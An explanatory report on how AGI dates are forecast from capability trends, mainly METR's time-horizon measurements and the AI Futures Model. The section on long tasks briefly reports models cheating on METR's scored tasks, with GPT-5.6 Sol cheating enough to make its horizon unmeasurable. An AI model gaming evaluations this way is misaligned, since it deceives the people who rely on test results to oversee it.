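# Weighing capability, revenue and automation trends in AGI forecasts

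## How a trend becomes an estimated date for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. All three estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then estimated when computers would match that rate.

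Forecasters now have more direct evidence because they can measure AI systems and the companies that build them. They track the length of the tasks that models complete, benchmark scores, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers and researchers. Much of this has grown fast and fairly steadily, so one way to estimate a date for AGI is to extend a trend until it reaches a value that looks like AGI. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, takes this approach. The group's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, but it warns against trusting any such model completely.

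### Dates as probabilities

An AGI forecast is a probability distribution over dates, with some chance of AGI by the end of 2027, a larger chance by 2030, and so on. People usually quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

A median date alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of a probability curve that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held in early 2026. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Most people who hear "four years" will think of roughly three to five years, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, caused similar confusion because its title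 names the year they then thought most likely. Their medians were later, and they eventually added a note to say so.

### Which milestone?

The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the word AGI in favour of sharper milestones, and three of them recur in the forecasting literature.

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Roughly, a company would choose a SAR over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The group's model uses a more exact definition, under which a TED-AI must be able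 to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

The choice of milestone can move the date by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that produced a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close together, so much of the 69-year gap presumably comes from the wording. More precisely defined milestones produce dates that are closer but still different. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought a SAR was likely in 2027 but gave only a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

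Some predictions have to be made more precise before anyone can check them. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into three tests: virtually full automation of AI research, of the remote part of most other scientific research, and of the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The prediction would have failed if AI clearly could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. The probability was also unclear, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% and "could" suggests rather less. The post put Anthropic's implied probability at about 50% and its own estimate at 6%.

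### The calculation

Suppose an indicator grows exponentially, so that it doubles in a fixed time. After a time *t* its value is the current value × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time). Set that equal to the threshold, the value that the forecaster takes to correspond to the milestone, and solve for *t*:

time remaining = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current value)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to go. Take an invented indicator that stands at 5 today, doubles every 4 months and has a threshold of 5,120. The ratio is 1,024, which is ten doublings, so the threshold is 40 months away. A forecaster who starts the clock in January 2027 gets May 2030. (Where a source gives yearly growth, the doubling time in months is 12 ÷ log2 of the yearly factor. Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 3.6 months.)

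An error can enter through any of the three inputs. Here is what happens when one of them changes and the others stay put:

| Change | Months to the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Current value is 10 instead of 5 | 36 |
| Threshold is ten times higher | 53 |
| Threshold is ten times lower | 27 |
| Doubling time is 5 months instead of 4 | 50 |
| Doubling time is 6 months instead of 4 | 60 |

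The estimated date depends on the current value and the threshold only through the logarithm of their ratio, so an error in either one shifts the date fairly little. An error of a factor of two shifts it by one doubling time, and an error of a factor of ten shifts it by 3.3 doubling times, or about 13 months here.

In practice, the threshold adds far more uncertainty to the date than the current value does, because forecasters can measure the current value, but nobody has seen a system at the threshold. One example is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In the *AI Futures Model* post, Kokotajlo wondered whether automated coding needs a horizon of one month or of 100 years. The two differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings, which would take almost three and a half years at 4 months per doubling. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby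 Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's view that even if the trend holds perfectly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI.

An error in the doubling time, by contrast, scales the whole interval. If the doubling time is 20% too short, the remaining wait looks 20% shorter than it is, whatever the threshold. The resulting error in months is largest when the milestone is far off. With only two doublings left, the difference between a doubling time of 4 months and one of 5 moves the date by just two months. A tenfold disagreement about the threshold still moves it by 13 months, so one should expect arguments about the doubling time to fade as a milestone gets closer and arguments about the threshold to get worse.

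Published error bars often exclude uncertainty about the choice of threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), extrapolated to the date when AI would have a one-month horizon on software tasks. METR randomly perturbed its data 10,000 times for each source of error it tested, and got a central estimate of mid-2029 with an 80% interval only about two years wide. But it chose the one-month threshold itself, partly because new hires start to produce value after about that long. The interval covers uncertainty about when the trend reaches that threshold, but not about whether reaching it would matter.

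The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a real example of changed inputs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his threshold for an AC from three years to one. His median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model is more elaborate than the formula above, but the formula can roughly estimate the effect of each change. Dividing the threshold by three saves 1.6 doublings, about six months at the new rate, and the faster doubling cuts the remaining time by 27%. His colleague Eli Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

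### Will the trend continue, and will it still mean the same thing?

Every extrapolation assumes that growth will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if it doesn't. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute (the amount of computation used in training) and on the quality of algorithms, which improves through experiments that also use compute. Both the horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. The model therefore implies that the horizon's growth rate is a constant multiple of compute's growth rate, so if compute's growth rate halves, the horizon's doubling time doubles.

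If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's own spending projections imply, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress needed comes during the slowdown.

The same thing happens with the invented indicator if its doubling time goes from 4 months to 8 after five doublings. The original threshold then takes 60 months to reach instead of 40, and the threshold ten times higher takes 87 instead of 53, so the tenfold disagreement moves the date by 27 months instead of 13. The errors therefore aren't independent, and a forecaster who is unsure about both the threshold and future growth should have a longer late tail than either doubt would produce alone.

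Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of their compute result on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. The relation between compute and horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top, but they do not call this evidence decisive. Their main model also treats compute as the only input to better algorithms. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that AI labour does not itself drive rapid progress in algorithms, and many forecasts of early AGI depend on the opposite assumption.

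If AI speeds up AI research, the trend bends upwards. It could also bend upwards because later doublings are easier than earlier ones, which would make the growth superexponential, with a shrinking doubling time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points out that a single parameter for this effect could move the AC date in the original AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. Data from the early part of a curve can't determine the value of such a parameter. The AI Futures Project suggests guessing, as a rule of thumb, that a straight-line trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

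The other assumption is that the indicator keeps its relation to the milestone, which can fail even if the trend line stays straight. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord argues that recent large gains came mostly in areas like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and training can reward what worked. Most other jobs lack such a check. He adds that AI keeps going from weak to near-perfect scores on benchmarks, and that nobody can tell whether one or ten more layers of ability remain after that.

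*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges that its forecast concerns software tasks and not AGI. It also notes that abilities in different areas have tended to rise together, so a system with a one-month software horizon might well be broadly capable. Both points seem right. A coding indicator is a reasonable guide to an Automated Coder but a much less reliable one to a TED-AI, because the second forecast needs that correlation to hold across work the indicator doesn't measure.

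### Effective compute

Because the slope of a trend over time can change, some forecasters first plot the indicator against effective compute instead of time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, if better algorithms or data let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, the same hardware budget now counts as three times as much effective compute.

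The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires and, separately, how fast effective compute will grow. A chip shortage slows that growth and automated research speeds it up, and the forecast includes both explicitly rather than leaving them implicit in a slope fitted to past dates.

Kwa's model for METR is small enough to show the workings. He has compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and software efficiency 5-fold a year at the start of 2026, so effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. The share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve:

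*f* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*v* × ln(*E* ÷ *E*half)))

Here *E* is effective compute, *E*half is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly capability turns into automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*). Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between 4.5 and 67. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, this step takes between 7 and 20 months. As AI automates more tasks, people concentrate on those it can't do yet, and software improves faster. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa describes his parameter values as basically educated guesses.

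Effective compute is hard to measure. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold software progress a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Using a single scale is also a simplification, because some innovations help more when more compute is used. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at one level of compute, and 26 times as efficient at a level thirty times higher. Forecasters also still have to set a threshold for how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and they usually do this by extrapolating one of the same indicators.

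### If nobody slows down

Many published forecasts depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had been unclear about whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. They chose the second, and their November forecasts likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kwa similarly thinks any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036, provided that progress doesn't stall and nobody deliberately slows it.

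An unconditional forecast must also assign a probability to the slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2029 if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance if governments or companies do, and thinks intervention is 25% likely. The unconditional chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. The forecaster's unconditional median is therefore the end of 2029, later than the median assuming no intervention, even though the measurements of AI are the same.

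Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that either an agreement among the labs or government action would lengthen timelines. Neither shows up in a capability trend until it happens. Comparing a conditional median with a survey or forecasting site that asks when AGI will actually arrive is therefore misleading, since two people who agree about the technology can give different dates. Forecasts also become harder to score, because if companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a SAR, the miss will be little evidence of whether the extrapolation was any good.

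## METR's time horizons: how long a task AI can complete

Most of the forecasts described so far rely on one trend, METR's time horizon. METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A task that takes a programmer two hours is easier to picture than a benchmark score of 71%.

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works on its own for two hours, because models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results. For long tasks, METR wants ones that people can't split up, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one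 each.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a suite of computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail. The shortest tasks take people a second or so and the longest more than 20 hours. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about 8 hours.

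METR then times professionals doing the tasks. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

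Next, the model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and reviewers look through the runs that might involve cheating. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to this:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

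Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length *t*, and METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Putting in 0.8 for *p* and solving for *t* gives the other figure that METR publishes:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, close to what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, has an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 11 minutes, about a tenth as long. The curve implies a 91% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour one. With a slope of 1, the model's 80% horizon would be 3 hours. A forecaster who requires reliable work is therefore using a much shorter horizon that depends heavily on the slope.

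A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help with only some of its failures. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

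METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI because they usually have more steps, and models struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. The data fitted this well. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under 4 minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks that took more than about 4 hours.

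### From seven months to 131 days

The first results came out in March 2025 and used about 170 tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes, which is almost twelve doublings in a little over six years.

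In January 2026 METR brought in a larger suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* uses 228 tasks, of which 31 should take people 8 hours or more, up from 14. The doubling times changed too:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely moved, but METR reused the oldest models' scores instead of retesting them. From 2023 onwards the doubling time got a fifth shorter, mainly because METR's estimates for existing models changed. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes on the old suite to 3.6 on the new one, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the gap between them grew from four doublings to nearly six. These two models moved more than most, and the new doubling time of 131 days is within the old suite's interval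 of 129 to 211 days. Still, a good part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the test. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and that the new suite is better overall.

In a forecast, ten more doublings would take 5.4 years at 196 days each, 3.6 years at 131 days and 2.4 years at 89 days. The 89-day figure is based on the least data, and METR gives no interval for it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, and warned that this could be an artifact of which tasks METR measures. About four months is a reasonable estimate from the 2023–2025 data, but the data don't settle whether the doubling time is closer to three months or five.

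### Running out of long tasks

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the estimate fell to just under 12 hours. The procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves a bit too flat and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

That correction is small next to the statistical uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected figure. The upper end is about twelve times the lower, a gap of nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling, so we can't tell from this measurement whether Opus 4.6 was behind the trend, on it or well ahead of it.

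To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The suite has enough for a model with a 30-minute horizon, but it has few tasks longer than 12 hours and none longer than 30. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the estimated success rate on longer tasks is therefore mostly a guess based on its results on shorter ones.

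A model near the limit of the task suite can therefore get a longer 50% horizon by failing easy tasks. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so if a model fails a two-minute task that it should almost certainly pass, the best fit is a flatter curve. With no long tasks to constrain the other end, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

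In early April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Five weeks later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted those runs. Counting them as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gave about 11 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and left several of the most informative long tasks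 without data. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This inference is sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use the model as new evidence that the trend continued.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to The Information's reporting, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

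The new figure roughly fits the earlier trend. If a working week means 40 hours, going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or about seven and a half months at the rate METR estimated in January. Counting from February, the trend would reach 40 hours in early October. The new figure is above the January forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR. She forecast a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with only about a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra took different tests, and the GPT-4 and GPT-5 example shows how much a new suite can change the numbers by itself.

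### Human times that nobody measured

Timing people gets harder as tasks get longer. A specialist has to spend days on a single attempt, and if the attempt fails, there is no completion time to record. METR measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across the whole suite, an expert's estimate is used instead of measured times for 29% of tasks. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

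These estimates are rough. METR compared them with measured times for tasks where it had both, and calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the task's true length. Timing a single human attempt isn't much more accurate, with 80% of times falling within a factor of about three.

These random errors don't cancel out at the top of the range. Suppose that many tasks truly take about 6 hours and METR's estimates for them scatter widely. The tasks labeled 20 hours will mostly be ones METR overestimated, so a strong model that passes them gets credit for 20-hour tasks after doing 6-hour ones. To estimate how big this effect might be, METR added extra random noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon of Opus 4.6 rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a horizon of about 7.6 hours instead of 12. The method is shaky because it extends a trend into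 a region with no data, and METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

Other errors come from how METR times people. Its contractors don't know the code they work on, so they probably take longer than someone who uses it every day. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Ignoring failed attempts, on the other hand, makes the recorded times too short. If two of three programmers give up on a task and the third finishes in an hour, METR records an hour, although the task is clearly harder than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.

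Forecasters care more about the growth rate than the horizons, and it is less sensitive to errors in METR's times. If those times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, and the slope of the trend stays the same. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, an error of that size in the current horizon moves a forecast date by about five months.

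The exception is an error that grows with task length. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest programmers. An ordinary expert would then need even longer for the long tasks than their labeled times, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without data that METR hasn't released. A similar worry is that task times are measured in the early part of the trend but mostly estimated in the latest part.

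### How much depends on the choice of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Removing even a small share of the tasks can change a result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and a developer may have trained on it, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. The 50% horizon changed by 5–10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

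Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The most likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is very good at optimisation problems, and the suite has several long ones. A suite with more long debugging tasks and fewer long optimisation tasks might have given the same model a time horizon of 7 hours.

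Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found a subtler problem with METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and let the relation between human time and difficulty take whatever rising shape fitted best. It was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

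Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result affects how to read the faster trend since 2023. On the new suite, the GPT-4 versions of 2023 had horizons of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of an hour. The best models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch during the period that produced the 131-day figure. Some of those doublings were presumably easy, which is a reason to be careful about expecting the next ones to come as easily. However, the growth after early 2025 lies beyond the flat stretch and hasn't slowed.

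### Clean tasks and messy work

A computer can score a task only if someone has defined success in advance. That rules out much of what people do at work, where goals are vague, other people's opinions matter and a result can be technically correct but useless. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

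The gap is easy to see in code, which can be checked both by automated tests and by people. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, models fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check whether the fixes work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers of such software would reject about half of the fixes that pass, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. The tests check only whether the program behaves correctly, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards.

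A rejection rate like this shortens a time horizon more than one might expect. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, the share they accepted could never exceed 50%, so the model would have no 50% horizon by their standard, however well it scored on the automatic version. This is a crude illustration, since the rejection rate surely varies with task length and maintainers reject human code too. But it shows how a moderate drop in success can reduce a horizon from hours to minutes. For a model like Opus 4.6, success declines so gradually as tasks get longer that a small drop in the whole curve makes it cross 50% at a much shorter task length.

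METR's November update includes some tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. None was good enough for METR to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But on the design task, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when every model of a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. METR has far too few of these tasks to fit a trend.

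In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar test in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's combined benchmark index. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Does the trend hold for other kinds of work?

A short horizon in messy work wouldn't matter much to a forecaster if it were growing as fast as the horizon for software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared growth rates by estimating time horizons on other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and for operating a computer through its screen. Many of these benchmarks lacked human times for each task, so METR used coarser data. It found broadly similar exponential growth across domains, but the horizons themselves differed by more than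 a factor of 100.

A domain that trails software by a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software horizon in just under four years if its horizon doubled every seven months, or in about two years and five months if it doubled every 131 days. On this view, other domains will follow the software trend after a delay. The comparison only partly supports this view, because other benchmarks also need a scoring rule and so leave out the same judgment-heavy work as METR's own suite.

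Newer data from inside the AI companies, however, suggests shorter horizons than METR's chart does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about the research tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, he estimated horizons of roughly 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

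The exact ratios may be inaccurate. Naam compared the companies' data with horizons that he inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not with METR's measurements of the same models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too unclear to satisfy, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis. Still, the direction is hard to dispute, because according to Faisal, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

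Naam's more important claim is that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If the horizon for real work is 33 times shorter than METR's but grows at the same rate, real work lags by five doublings, or about 22 months. If it grows more slowly, the lag keeps increasing, and nobody can use METR's chart to predict when real work will reach a given horizon. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish that growth is slower. The mix of tasks may also have changed as employees learned to hand over harder ones, in which case the figures understate how much the models improved.

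## From time horizons to a date for automated coding

METR's trend can only give a date for automated coding once someone decides how long a time horizon it requires. The most detailed published attempt is the AI Futures Model of December 2025. Thomas Kwa, whose simpler model for METR has 8 parameters, counts 33 in this one. The AI Futures Model uses METR's trend only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs.

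### How the model gets to an Automated Coder

The modellers plot METR's horizons against effective compute and extend the trend to the horizon they think an automated coder (AC) would need. Suppose that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumes, and that the horizon doubles every 4 months. Each doubling then corresponds to a 2.35-fold rise in effective compute. Ten doublings would take 40 months and correspond to a rise of about 5,000-fold.

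The rest of the model estimates when a company will have that much effective compute. As in Kwa's model, automation makes software improve faster. But experiments also need chips, so the supply of chips limits how much research would speed up, even with unlimited free coding.

To count as an AC, an AI must be able to do as much coding on its own as all the company's human coders could do without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power. The automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, because the modellers expect AI to eventually do every coding task better than people. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, AI would never quite automate everything. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, and in his own model automation approaches 100% without reaching it.

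### Why this is not yet a date for AGI

When AI does all the coding, people still decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The AI Futures Project models this skill, called research taste, separately as the value a researcher gets out of each experiment. Lifland's median assumption was that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much value as a typical one. In the model, AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when, using 1% of the company's compute, its taste matches what the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one.

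The wait between the AC and the SAR depends partly on how good AI taste already is when coding is automated. Early evidence suggests it could be quite good. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans, though only on research questions with checkable answers. Because of this work, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves.

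After the SAR, progress could speed up or slow down. With the December model's median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster instead. More chips would speed up progress in either case. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, a milestone well beyond TED-AI, would arrive within a year of the AC, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years.

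The last step, to TED-AI, has the least evidence behind it. The model tracks skill at AI research and converts it into skill at everything else using what the modellers call a very rough translation. Kokotajlo said he didn't trust the model all that much on when automated coding will arrive, and trusted it even less on what happens afterward.

### A worked example

The AI Futures Project states its AC threshold as an 80% horizon, so the starting value has to be an 80% horizon too. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, it was 15 minutes, according to titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.) One work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 8,000 times as long, or 13.0 doublings. Three work-years are 14.6 doublings. With the clock starting in March 2025 and a plain exponential trend, the dates are:

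| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | January 2030 | August 2033 |

METR's original study gives a long-run doubling time of 7 months, and Kokotajlo estimates the recent doubling time at 4 months. METR's best-known figures are for 50% horizons, but it reports a very similar trend for 80% horizons.

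Tripling the threshold delays the AC by 6 months in the fast column and 11 in the slow one. Switching from the fast column to the slow one delays it by more than three years. Changing the starting point to Claude Opus 4.6 moves the dates by only two to five months. That model, from February 2026, had an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, so the horizon had doubled about every five months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a rate between those of the two columns.

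Kokotajlo's actual median in April 2026 was mid-2028, about a year earlier than the table gives for his threshold and doubling time. Most of the difference presumably arises because the table leaves out AI speeding up its own development and successive doublings getting easier.

### What horizon is long enough?

Some forecasters have chosen thresholds far outside the range of one to three years. For the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland chose 10 years and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. Their milestone was the "superhuman coder", which is somewhat more demanding than an AC. The two thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, a gap of just over two years if time horizons double every 4 months and nearly four years if they double every 7 months.

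Nobody can settle this by measurement, because it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) asks whether such an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person. Projects that last months also usually require people to work together, but all of METR's tasks are self-contained.

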